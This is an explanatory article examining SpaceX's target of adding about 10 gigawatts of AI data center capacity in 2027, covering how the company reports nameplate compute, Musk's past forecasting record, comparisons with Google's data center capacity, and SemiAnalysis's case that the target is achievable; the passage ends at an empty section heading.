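# SpaceX's plan to add 10 gigawatts of AI data center capacity in 2027

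## How SpaceX became a data center company, and what a gigawatt of compute is

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, plans to add about 10 gigawatts (GW) of ground-based computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2027. That would bring its total to about 13 GW by the end of that year, up from 1.7 GW at the end of September 2026. SpaceX raised its target to that level on an earnings call on October 20, 2026, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compares the company's promises with its cash. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the fullest argument that SpaceX can do it.

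A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power equal to a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). People in the data center business use it for several quantities that can differ by half or more for the same site.

### From rockets to data centers

SpaceX took over its first AI data centers from xAI, a startup that Musk founded in 2023 to develop AI models and that is best known for the chatbot Grok. In 2024 xAI opened Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX said in the May 2026 version of its share prospectus that the first part of Colossus took 122 days to bring online. xAI managed this partly by reusing the shell of an existing building. A second complex, Colossus 2, followed, with data centers in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

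SpaceX announced its acquisition of xAI on February 2, 2026, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026), and the merger took effect the same day. SpaceX paid in shares, according to Futurum's *SpaceX S-1*. The deal included the social network X, which xAI had absorbed in March 2025. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX restated its past accounts to include xAI's results. Its filings therefore include data center capacity and spending from before the merger, when xAI built and owned the data centers.

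SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market in June 2026 and now reports its computing capacity to investors every quarter. Mike Bavto, who writes for the data center directory Baxtel, calculated that AI's share of SpaceX's capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, turbines and chips) rose from about a tenth in 2023 to 86% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bavto, 2026). He also noted that only about ten minutes of SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company were about rockets.

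In the second quarter, SpaceX's AI division brought in $2.6 billion and its space division $962 million, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, although the satellite internet service Starlink still earned more than either. By the third quarter the AI division, which SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence, accounted for $7.56 billion of $14.6 billion in total revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). The division's revenue includes advertising on X and subscriptions to Grok and the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX bought during the year, but renting out computing capacity has also become a large business. xAI built Colossus to train Grok, and since May 2026 SpaceX has leased much of its capacity to other AI developers, beginning with Anthropic.

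### What an AI data center contains

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In an AI data center, graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the computing. These chips carry out many simple calculations at the same time. SpaceX uses GPUs made by Nvidia. The GPUs sit on circuit boards with memory and conventional processors, and the boards slide into racks, metal cabinets about the height of a person. Nvidia's NVL72 design puts 72 GPUs in one rack and links them so closely that software can treat them almost as one large processor.

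Switches and cables then join the racks into a cluster. Training a large AI model involves splitting one calculation among many thousands of GPUs, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. This is one reason to put the GPUs close together, and it helps explain why companies build single sites larger than would have made sense for ordinary web services.

The rest of the site keeps the racks running. Transformers and switchgear bring electricity down to a usable voltage and distribute it around the building. Batteries cover short interruptions and smooth sudden swings in demand. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the site also needs a cooling system big enough to remove that heat for as long as the computers run. In the densest racks, liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and pumps and outdoor cooling units expel that heat from the building.

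The industry gives the size of a data center in watts because engineers can use that figure to estimate how many turbines, transformers and cooling units the site needs, and because the electricity supply in many places limits how much a company can build. Floor area and GPU counts are poor guides, since a modern AI rack draws many times the power of an older one in the same space, and the power each GPU needs changes with every generation.

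Bavto reports that Northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, has 245 facilities with 9.9 GW in operation. The average facility there has about 40 MW, so one gigawatt is the capacity of about 25 of them.

### Four ways to measure the same site

The power that the computers draw is the IT power. The power that the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and the energy lost in transformers and cables, is the facility power. Engineers express the relation between them as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

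PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. At a PUE of 1.2, every 100 MW of computing needs another 20 MW for overhead.

Nameplate capacity is the power the installed equipment would draw at full load, like the wattage printed on an appliance. The actual draw is usually lower. The capacity of the power supply is the most that the generators or grid connection could deliver.

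An example with invented round numbers shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a site holds 100,000 GPUs, each with a rated draw of 2 kilowatts including its share of the surrounding computer equipment. The nameplate capacity is 200 MW. If the computers run at an average of 80% of their rating, the average IT power is 160 MW. With a PUE of 1.2, the site needs 240 MW at full load, and a cautious operator might install 300 MW of generators so that some can be shut down for repair.

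| Measure | What it counts | Example site |
|---|---|---|
| Average IT power | Electricity the computers actually draw | 160 MW |
| Nameplate compute capacity | Rated draw of all the installed computers | 200 MW |
| Facility power at full load | Computers plus cooling, losses and other overhead | 240 MW |
| Power supply capacity | What the generators or grid connection can deliver | 300 MW |

All four numbers describe one site, and a press release could truthfully use any of them.

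SpaceX reports nameplate capacity, which its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), defines as the number of GPUs installed at the end of the period multiplied by their "all-in power draw". The figure excludes cooling, distribution losses, lighting, security systems and other building overhead, and SpaceX states that it does not represent actual consumption or use. The definition doesn't list what "all-in" includes. Since the figure excludes building overhead, the term probably covers the GPU plus its share of the processors, memory and networking around it. If so, SpaceX's gigawatts measure IT power at full load.

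The reported figure understates the electricity supply that the sites need. At an assumed PUE of 1.2, 1.7 GW of nameplate capacity would require a little over 2 GW for the sites as a whole. The figure can also overstate the computing that SpaceX is doing, because an idle GPU counts as much as a busy one, and a GPU installed on the last day of a quarter counts in full. The definition requires only that a GPU be installed, not that it has passed its first tests or that a customer has begun to pay for it.

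Bavto complained after the August earnings call that SpaceX had never defined nameplate compute. SpaceX didn't define it on the call, but the definition had been in the prospectus since before the share sale. His other warning is sounder. Musk has given separate, larger figures for the power and cooling that SpaceX intends to have ready, and those are not gigawatts of compute. PUE explains only part of the difference. Musk told analysts on the call that SpaceX wants "far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs". GPUs are the expensive part of a data center, so it makes sense to have spare turbines rather than idle chips. A completed power plant at a SpaceX site is therefore weak evidence that the computers to use it have arrived.

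### Why a gigawatt does not fix the amount of computation

Even a carefully defined gigawatt measures a data center's electrical capacity rather than how much computing it does. Each generation of GPU tends to perform more calculations for the same electricity. If a new chip does twice as many calculations per watt as an old one, an operator could replace every GPU in a building and double its output without changing its nameplate capacity.

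SpaceX's Colossus sites currently run on Nvidia's H100 systems and the newer GB200 and GB300, which belong to the Blackwell generation, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. For 2027, SpaceX intends to install mainly Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. If the new systems deliver the usual gain in efficiency, SpaceX's computing output will grow by a larger factor than its power capacity.

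Better software also increases how much AI a company can get from a gigawatt. On the August call, Musk argued that "intelligence per watt" is rising quickly, citing smaller and smaller AI models that can do more and more. He suggested that an H100, by then an old chip, might one day run an AI comparable to a human engineer, which is speculation about future models. Such models would do more useful work with the same number of calculations, a separate improvement from chips that do more calculations with the same electricity. A gigawatt figure doesn't account for either improvement, so it is a good measure of how much a company has to build, power and cool, but only a rough measure of how much AI it will get.

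### The capacity SpaceX has reported

SpaceX's figures for nameplate capacity go back to the end of 2023, when xAI had no data center of its own in operation.

| Date | Nameplate capacity |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 0 GW |
| End of 2024 | 0.3 GW |
| March 31, 2025 | 0.3 GW |
| June 30, 2025 | 0.4 GW |
| End of 2025 | 0.8 GW |
| March 31, 2026 | 1.0 GW |
| June 30, 2026 | 1.4 GW |
| September 30, 2026 | 1.7 GW |

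The figures up to March 2026 come from the prospectus, except the one for June 2025. SpaceX (2026) gave that figure and the one for June 2026 on its August call, and Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026) reported both. The September figure comes from EconoTimes' account of the third-quarter results, which also gives 1.4 GW for June and so at least agrees with the earlier series. Comparing the quarters assumes that SpaceX still uses the definition it published in June.

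SpaceX reports its capacity to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the 0.3 GW it added in the third quarter could be anything from about 0.2 to 0.4 GW, and the apparent slowdown from 0.4 GW in the second quarter may not be real. The annual change is more reliable. Between June 2025 and June 2026, SpaceX and xAI added about 1 GW, a tenth of what SpaceX plans to add in 2027.

The company expects to add capacity faster before then. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, projected on the October call that nameplate capacity would approach 2 GW by the end of that month and reach 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of December, EconoTimes reported. To get there, SpaceX has to install 0.8 to 1.3 GW in the last three months of 2026, roughly three to four times what it installed in the previous three months.

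## What SpaceX has said it will build, and by when

SpaceX has given two targets for its AI data center capacity at the end of 2027. On an earnings call in August 2026, Musk suggested that the company would have a total of about 10 GW by then. On another earnings call in October, he said it would add 10 GW during 2027 alone, for a total of about 13 GW.

### August: a total "closer to 10 gigawatts"

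On August 4 Musk said that SpaceX expected to end 2026 with over 2 GW of compute. He said the total at the end of 2027 would probably be several times higher and might "be closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5 gigawatts of compute", according to the edited transcript that SpaceX published. Taken literally, that means anything above 7.5 GW. Johnsen repeated the 2026 figure in his prepared remarks but gave none for 2027.

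Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, then asked Musk to confirm that he expected close to 10 GW of nameplate compute. Musk, who spoke only of "compute", didn't object to the term, which is some evidence that his target uses the same measure as SpaceX's quarterly reports. Jonas also asked how clearly Musk could foresee getting the permits, chips and turbines that the target would need. Musk didn't mention permits, but he pointed to the planned surplus of power and cooling and to an "understanding" that Nvidia would supply SpaceX with a large share of its 2027 output.

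Three days later, SemiAnalysis reported that Musk "conservatively" aimed to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, and perhaps well over 10 GW. The 6 to 8 GW range does not appear in the edited transcript. SpaceX warns that the transcript may contain errors, but its wording of Musk's forecast matches the unedited captions that SpaceX (2026) released with the webcast. SemiAnalysis may have calculated the range by subtracting the 2 GW expected by the end of 2026 from a total of 8 to 10 GW, which would be a fair reading of what Musk said. The word "conservatively" is harder to justify, because it presents a loose guess as a minimum.

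### October: 10 GW more, 13 GW in total

On October 20 Musk raised the figures for 2026 and 2027. He expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of 2026, with SpaceX installing about 200,000 GB300s a month. For 2027, Cape Fear Advisors quote him as "highly confident of 10 gigawatts incremental". He also said he would be "surprised if we brought on less than 13 gigawatts" by the end of that year.

Accounts differ slightly on how confident Musk was. A Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), uses a phrase closer to "fairly confident". Musk was speaking English, so the English version is probably nearer to his words, but the published transcripts aren't fully reliable either. Cape Fear Advisors compared three of them and found that two have Johnsen forecasting 2.2 GW for the end of October, while the third has nearly 2 GW.

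| Date of statement | Speaker | Forecast | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 4 | Musk and Johnsen | Over 2 GW in total by the end of 2026 | "Expect" |
| August 4 | Musk | A total closer to 10 GW than 5 GW by the end of 2027 | "May" |
| October 20 | Johnsen | 2.2 GW, or nearly 2 GW, by the end of October 2026 | Transcripts differ on the figure |
| October 20 | Musk | 2.5 to 3 GW in total by the end of 2026 | Given as a range |
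| October 20 | Musk | 10 GW added during 2027 | "Highly confident" |
| October 20 | Musk | At least 13 GW in total by the end of 2027 | "Surprised" if less |
| October 20 | Musk | Over 20 GW of compute in 2027 | "A small possibility" |

Musk's expected total for the end of 2027 rose by about 3 GW in eleven weeks, and his language became firmer. To add 10 GW in a year, SpaceX would have to install an average of 0.83 GW a month, nearly as much as it installed in the whole year to June 2026.

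Musk gave one milestone that can be checked earlier. According to 金融界, SpaceX plans to finish a training cluster with 440,000 Vera Rubin units by the end of June 2027. If these are individual GPUs and each draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, the cluster would draw almost 0.9 GW. That would be large for a single cluster, but less than a tenth of the capacity SpaceX intends to add during the year.

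### How 10 GW and 13 GW fit together

The two October figures describe the same plan. Adding 10 GW in 2027 would bring the total to 13 GW only if SpaceX ends 2026 with 3 GW, the top of its range for that year. If it ends 2026 with 2.5 GW, it will need to add 10.5 GW.

Press coverage has often blurred the difference between total and added capacity. In August, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* treated 10 GW as the total, which was correct at the time, since seven times 1.4 GW is 9.8 GW. In November, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* correctly gave 10 GW as the amount to be added in 2027, but it described the other 3 GW as "existing" when the latest figure SpaceX had reported was 1.7 GW. Someone who read only the two headlines could easily think the target hadn't changed.

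SemiAnalysis has also mixed total capacity with capacity added during the year. In August it forecast about 10 GW "by year-end 2027" and, later in the same article, asked whether SpaceX could build more than 10 GW in 2027 alone. On November 3 its analysts Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) wrote in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX had raised its estimate to "~13GW in 2027". If that figure means added capacity, the total would be about 16 GW, which Musk did not forecast.

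The same article describes building 13 GW in a year and a half. This modestly overstates the new capacity needed, because xAI and SpaceX had already built a total of 1.4 GW by the middle of 2026, 18 months before the end of 2027. Reaching 13 GW by the end of 2027 means adding 11.6 GW in the 18 months from the middle of 2026, or 11.3 GW in the 15 months from the end of September 2026.

The deadline can also shift when later articles repeat the phrase. *SpaceX Might Build More AI Compute In 18 Months Than Google Has* (Hawkins, 2026), dated November 26, describes a plan to outbuild Google "within the next year and a half". Counted from that date, the deadline would be May 2028, five months after the one Musk gave.

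### Ground sites, not satellites

EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) reports that Musk's 10 GW forecast covers land-based computing. SpaceX has separately proposed an orbital data center of up to a million satellites. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellite communications in the United States, had opened that proposal to public comment by November 1 but had not authorized SpaceX to operate the data center.

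The two plans are easy to confuse because Musk talks about both in gigawatts. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) quotes a February 2026 podcast interview in which he predicted that in about five years SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing into space every year. The 10 GW planned for 2027 is much smaller, but it is for data centers on the ground, and the orbital prediction has no bearing on whether SpaceX can finish them that year.

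SpaceX plans to start launching AI satellites, called Starmind, in 2027. In August, Musk described the design as essentially an optimized version of Nvidia's 72-GPU Vera Rubin computer. Even if SpaceX counted these satellites, they could add little to the 10-gigawatt target, because it would take about 7,000 satellites to provide one gigawatt, assuming 2 kilowatts per GPU.

### A forecast, not a commitment

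Musk presented the 10 GW as his own expectation, and SpaceX wouldn't owe anyone compensation just for adding 6 GW instead. A company commits itself when it signs a contract to deliver something by a certain date, or places an order that it can't cancel without paying.

SpaceX itself labels its compute plans as forecasts. Andrea Williams, its head of investor relations, opened the August call by warning that "actual events or results could differ materially" from the executives' predictions. Cape Fear Advisors note that the company's October results release lists its "ability to expand nameplate compute" among its forward-looking statements. US securities law gives listed companies considerable protection against investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided that they label the forecasts and warn of the risks. These warnings are standard, so they aren't a sign that SpaceX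 privately doubts the target. Because of them, missing the target would probably damage SpaceX's credibility more than its legal position.

The computing capacity figures for the end of 2027 have come from Musk, while Johnsen's forecasts have covered the next few months. The Next Web described the August call as following a familiar pattern in which Musk made vast claims and his executives walked them back. When Johnsen carefully presented $100 billion in annualized revenue in December as a target, Musk cut in to say that it was "not a question mark".

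Musk lowered his forecast for launches of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, in the same eleven weeks that he raised the computing target. In August he said SpaceX would probably be launching Starship at least once a day within a year. By October, 金融界 reported, he expected one launch a week at some point in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second half, with a possible further increase before the end of the year. That cut his forecast for August 2027 from at least seven launches a week to about two.

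SpaceX's spending plans are better evidence that it is acting on the computing target. In August, Johnsen expected capital expenditure in each of the next two quarters to be similar to the second quarter's $18.4 billion. In October, after the fourth quarter had begun, he raised his forecast for that quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion.

### Musk's record on computing targets

Musk has set dated targets for AI computing since before xAI opened its first data center. SpaceX's later capacity figures can help to check four targets he posted on X. In June 2024 he wrote that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s would be online within a few months, and that the next big step would probably be about 300,000 of the newer B200s the following summer. In September 2024 he announced that the H100s were running and that the cluster would double to 200,000 GPUs in a few months. In January 2026 he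 called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 GW in April.

| Target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s online | A few months after June 2024 | On time, by Musk's account |
| Expansion to 200,000 GPUs | A few months after September 2024 | Roughly on time |
| About 300,000 B200s | Summer 2025 | About three to six months late |
| 1.5 GW at Colossus 2 | April 2026 | At least two months late |

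Most of the expansion to 200,000 GPUs must have been in place by December 2024, though the evidence is indirect. SpaceX reports 0.3 GW of nameplate capacity for the end of that year, which matches SemiAnalysis's figure for Colossus 1. That site eventually held about 200,000 GPUs of the H100 generation and 30,000 newer ones.

The B200 target slipped. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per GPU, the range Cape Fear Advisors use for the later GB300, another 300,000 GPUs would have added 0.4 to 0.6 GW and brought xAI's total to 0.7 to 0.9 GW. The company had 0.4 GW at the end of June 2025, 0.6 GW at the end of September, 0.8 GW at the end of the year and 1.0 GW in March 2026.

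The gap between Musk's statements and SpaceX's reported figures is clearest at Colossus 2. Musk described it as a gigawatt cluster in January 2026, but by SpaceX's figures, all its sites together had 0.8 GW two weeks earlier. Colossus 1 accounted for about 0.3 GW of that, leaving about 0.5 GW for Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 GW of compute in April, the combined total would have been about 1.8 GW, but SpaceX reported 1.4 GW for the end of June and 1.7 GW for the end of September. Musk may have meant the power supply or the whole facility rather than the computers. Even then, assuming the facility uses 1.2 times as much power as its computers (a PUE of 1.2), Colossus 2 would have needed 1.25 GW of computers to use 1.5 GW. Adding Colossus 1 brings the total to 1.55 GW, which SpaceX didn't reach until the third quarter.

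Musk's predictions were reliable for the next few months at a site already well under construction, but too optimistic about new chips and new sites, which the 2027 plan depends on heavily. If SpaceX added capacity at an even pace and ran three to six months behind, it would end 2027 with about 8 to 10.5 GW. That would miss the October target but satisfy the looser one from August. If more of the capacity came late in the year, the same delay would reduce the year-end total more. The earlier targets were also for additions of about a gigawatt or less, so they are better evidence of how quickly Musk's companies can fill one site than of whether SpaceX can build many at once.

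The next target due is the August target for the end of 2026. If Johnsen's forecast for October was right, SpaceX was close to the promised 2 GW two months early. The higher target of 2.5 to 3 GW is harder to meet, but the growth needed to reach 2.5 GW is only about a third of the average quarterly pace SpaceX would need in 2027.

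## The comparison with all of Google's data centers

Press coverage has often compared SpaceX's target with all the data center capacity Google has built. The comparison comes from SemiAnalysis, where Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in November that 13 GW was "roughly equivalent to all of Google's datacenter capacity from 1999-2026". SpaceX would build that much in a year and a half, and they say no company has ever built that much so quickly.

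Google doesn't publish its total capacity in gigawatts. The 13 GW estimate comes from SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a database that the firm compiles from permits, satellite images and similar evidence. Only clients who buy the model can see which sites make up the Google total. The data start in 2017, so the model can't show what Google built in each earlier year. The 13 GW is probably Google's capacity in 2026, not the sum of everything it has built since 1999, some of which it will have replaced.

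The model measures critical IT power, the most electricity that a building can supply to its computers. This measure is similar to SpaceX's nameplate capacity, since both leave out cooling. But critical IT power includes the full capacity of a half-empty Google building, while SpaceX counts only the GPUs it has installed.

Some coverage went further than SemiAnalysis did. The Tom's Hardware headline referred to "more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime capacity", but SemiAnalysis had compared electrical capacity rather than computation, and had described the two amounts as roughly equal.

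### What Google's electricity use implies

Anyone can make a rough check using Google's electricity consumption. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) covers the calendar year 2025, when the data centers of Google's parent company, Alphabet, used 42,415,800 megawatt-hours. That number comes from a schedule attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. The accounting firm carried out a limited review and found nothing that needed a material correction. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average draw was:

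42,415,800 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 4,842 MW, or about 4.8 GW

That 2025 average is little more than a third of 13 GW, but Google's data centers used 38.4% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). If their consumption has risen steadily at that rate and continues to, they were drawing about 5.7 GW at the end of 2025 and will be drawing about 7.9 GW at the end of 2026.

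Capacity is also larger than average use, partly because operators keep spare machines for failures and busy periods and Google opens buildings before it has filled them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centers, estimates that large AI data centers use 60–80% of their capacity on average. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts facility power to IT power using a default PUE of about 1.2 at peak load for companies such as Google.

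| Estimate for Google | Average for 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2026, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average draw | 4.8 GW | 5.7 GW | 7.9 GW |
| Facility capacity, if Google uses 60–80% of it | 6.1–8.1 GW | 7.1–9.5 GW | 9.9–13.1 GW |
| IT capacity, at a PUE of 1.2 | 5.0–6.7 GW | 5.9–7.9 GW | 8.2–10.9 GW |

This method puts Google's IT capacity at about 8 to 11 GW at the end of 2026. That range is probably a little low. Alphabet's electricity total includes what its own computers use in leased data centers, but Alphabet accounts for the cooling and other overhead there separately, so dividing the total by 1.2 removes some overhead that was never in it. Even if none of the total were overhead, the range would rise only to 9.9–13.1 GW, with SemiAnalysis's figure at the very top.

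Google may still have 13 GW. It has sharply increased its spending in 2026, so its capacity may be growing faster than its electricity use did in 2025. A model that counts empty halls will also give a higher total than one based on electricity use. Epoch AI's 60–80% figure is for AI data centers, and Google's ordinary servers may use a smaller share of their capacity. If SemiAnalysis has overestimated Google's capacity, SpaceX's 13 GW would exceed Google's total instead of matching it.

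### Other estimates of Google's capacity

The bank Wells Fargo made a much higher estimate of 15 GW for Alphabet at the end of 2025 and projected 35 GW by 2028, according to Reuters' *BUZZ-Wells Fargo highlights Alphabet's compute capacity edge*. If Google added those 20 GW evenly over three years, it would have about 22 GW at the end of 2026, two-thirds more than SpaceX's target for the end of 2027.

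The Wells Fargo figure is hard to reconcile with Google's electricity use. If Google has 15 GW of capacity and draws 5.7 GW, it is using only 38% of that capacity, well below Epoch AI's range. The bank may be counting power that Google has secured for sites it hasn't yet filled. That would be a reasonable measure of how much Google can grow, but it isn't comparable with SpaceX's count of installed GPUs.

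But 451 Research, part of S&P Global, expects Google's data center capacity to grow by more than 55% from current levels by 2030. At the 2025 rate, Google's electricity use would grow by 55% in about 16 months, so 451 Research is probably counting only projects it already knows about.

These estimates put Google at between 8 and 22 GW at the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 GW is sensible, but the outside evidence can confirm it only to within a factor of about two.

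### Twenty-seven years of building, most of it recent

The starting date of 1999 makes the contrast sound greater than it is. Google's data centers used more than twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2022, according to S&P Global, so in 2022 they drew less than 2.4 GW on average. If Google is drawing 7.9 GW at the end of 2026, it has added more than two-thirds of that in about four years, so SpaceX would mostly be matching recent construction.

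Yearly additions make a fairer comparison. The estimate from electricity use implies that Google is adding 2.3 to 3 GW of IT capacity in 2026, and Wells Fargo's projection implies nearly 7 GW a year. SpaceX, which is much newer to data centers, would be adding 10 GW in 2027, about one and a half times the Wells Fargo figure and more than three times the estimate from electricity use.

SpaceX hasn't yet built nearly that fast. In the year to June 2026, Google probably added at least twice as much capacity as SpaceX did, and SpaceX's total at the end of September was about an eighth of what Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute to Google. They are therefore comparing SpaceX's forecast capacity, most of which doesn't exist yet, with data centers that Google already runs.

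### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft are building

If Google has 13 GW at the end of 2026 and keeps growing at 38% a year, it will have about 18 GW by the end of 2027. SpaceX would then have about as much capacity as Google had a year earlier.

The large cloud companies mostly tell investors how much they will spend, not how many gigawatts they will add. In July, Google raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026). Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter, and its free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, was negative $9.1 billion, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Alphabet has also committed to $1.08 trillion of future payments, some due after 2031, according to Rijo's *Google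 ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in October that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). On that schedule, Google made its main decisions about 2027 in 2024 and 2025. SpaceX was still raising its 2027 target in October 2026.

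Amazon plans to spend more than Google in 2026, about $220 billion, though this includes robots and satellites as well as data centers. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon expects the figure to rise "significantly" in 2027. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is nearly 190,000 a month, close to the 200,000 GB300s a month that Musk gave for SpaceX in late 2026. Many of Amazon's chips are its own design, called Trainium, so similar numbers of chips don't mean similar amounts of power or computation.

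In August, SemiAnalysis estimated that Microsoft had contracted for over 10 GW of capacity since the start of 2026 through leases, rented computing, its own construction and power deals. Most of that will come into use in late 2027 and 2028, while SpaceX is trying to finish a similar amount by the end of 2027.

Spending forecasts put SpaceX roughly level with the largest data center builders in 2027. SemiAnalysis expected in August that SpaceX would spend $300 billion to $500 billion in 2027, "on par with what we expect from AWS and Google" (AWS is Amazon's cloud business). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion for all the large cloud companies that year, up from $777 billion in 2026. If AWS and Google each spent $500 billion, they would account for nearly all of that total, so the lower end of SemiAnalysis's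 range fits the consensus better. Equal spending may not add equal capacity, since Google and Amazon design many of their own chips and may pay less per gigawatt than SpaceX does.

### Why capacity is a poor measure of strength in AI

Google's data centers also run its search engine, YouTube and ordinary cloud services for other companies. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's data centers around Columbus, Ohio, have over 1 GW of capacity, of which AI uses about 500 MW. Columbus is one of Google's largest AI clusters, so the share of AI elsewhere is probably lower. Even if AI used half of Google's capacity everywhere, that would be about 6.5 GW out of 13 GW. SpaceX is building almost all of its capacity for AI, so its target is about twice as large as Google's present AI capacity.

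The difference in computation could be even larger, because SpaceX would fill most of its new space with chips from 2027, while Google's total includes many older machines. Google makes its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and its *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) credits Ironwood, a recent generation, with a 30-fold improvement in power efficiency. *As Google eyes exponential surge in serving capacity* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in late 2025 Google was aiming to double its capacity for serving AI models to users every six months. That would be a fourfold increase in a year, far more than the growth in its electricity use, so most of the gain would have to come from better chips and software.

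Counting chips avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each company owns and converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on how many simple calculations each chip can do per second. By that measure, Google had more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. The conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software, and it works better for training models than for running them.

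Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overhead. If overhead adds 20% (a PUE of 1.2), SpaceX's target of 13 GW of computers would need nearly 16 GW, or about half as much.

Owning that much computing power wouldn't make SpaceX the leading AI developer. It rents much of its capacity to other companies, including Google, so some of the computers in SpaceX's total would do Google's work. Google also sells some of its own capacity to cloud customers, but Pichai gives its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, priority even when this limits those sales, EconoTimes reported.

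Even that priority may not have been enough to keep DeepMind ahead. After Google replaced DeepMind's leadership in August 2026, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argued in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that the laboratory was failing in the long term while Google's cloud business benefited. Their judgment of DeepMind is an opinion, but cloud revenue did double in a year, to $31 billion in the third quarter, according to Gerut. A company with plenty of computing power can earn a great deal by renting it to rivals, whether or not its own models are the best.

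## The SemiAnalysis argument that the target is realistic

SemiAnalysis defended Musk's first target for 2027 in an article on August 7, 2026, and his higher October target in another on November 3. Only part of each article is free. The free parts are most detailed on how fast SpaceX builds and what its customers could earn, while most of the evidence about new sites and power supplies is available only to paying clients.

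### The six premises

SemiAnalysis doesn't set out its argument as a list, but the argument depends on six claims:

1. SpaceX has enough sites. In August, SemiAnalysis wrote that it had assessed every site suitable for SpaceX, but it gave the list only to clients. In the free part of the November article, Knuhtsen and colleagues discuss the Memphis area and two places in Texas, and they keep one more possible site for subscribers.
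2. SpaceX builds fast enough. SemiAnalysis argues this in public, mainly from the record in Memphis. It expected a new building there, known as MiniHard, to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after the walls started going up, and concluded that SpaceX had time to build many more.
3. SpaceX can find the power. SemiAnalysis expects it to rely heavily on gas-fired generators at its own sites. Only clients can see which generators are available, or how SpaceX will probably power its newest sites.
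4. SpaceX will get the chips. The free text offers little on this beyond rumors of a large order and Musk's statement that SpaceX would buy only from Nvidia. It has no estimate of how many chips Nvidia can make in 2027 or how many of them other customers have ordered.
5. SpaceX can pay. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to help finance the chips and high rents to cover much of the rest. The reasoning is public, but in August the Nvidia financing was an inference from Musk's choice of supplier.
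6. SpaceX will have customers. SemiAnalysis gives this its longest public argument. It names Microsoft as the likely largest customer, which was a forecast and not a report of a signed contract.

The plan needs all six claims to hold. If each were 90% likely and they were independent, the chance of that would be only 53%. But the claims depend on one another, because customers' rents would help to pay for the chips, and SpaceX can charge high rents only if it builds quickly. The overall chance is therefore probably higher than it would be if the claims were independent, but one long delay would make several of them less likely at once.

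SemiAnalysis conceded in August that building over 10 GW in a year "will be a different story" from what SpaceX had done in Memphis. The company would have to search the whole country for land with easy permitting and access to gas. SemiAnalysis believed there were more than enough suitable sites, but the free part of the article ends just before the discussion of them.

A summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn contains some details missing from the free text. It describes SpaceX buying second-hand turbines, replacing scarce transformers with Chinese-made power modules, and employing about 3,000 workers at the peak of construction at Colossus 2. These details help explain SpaceX's speed but don't identify any new sites.

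### How SemiAnalysis counts data centers

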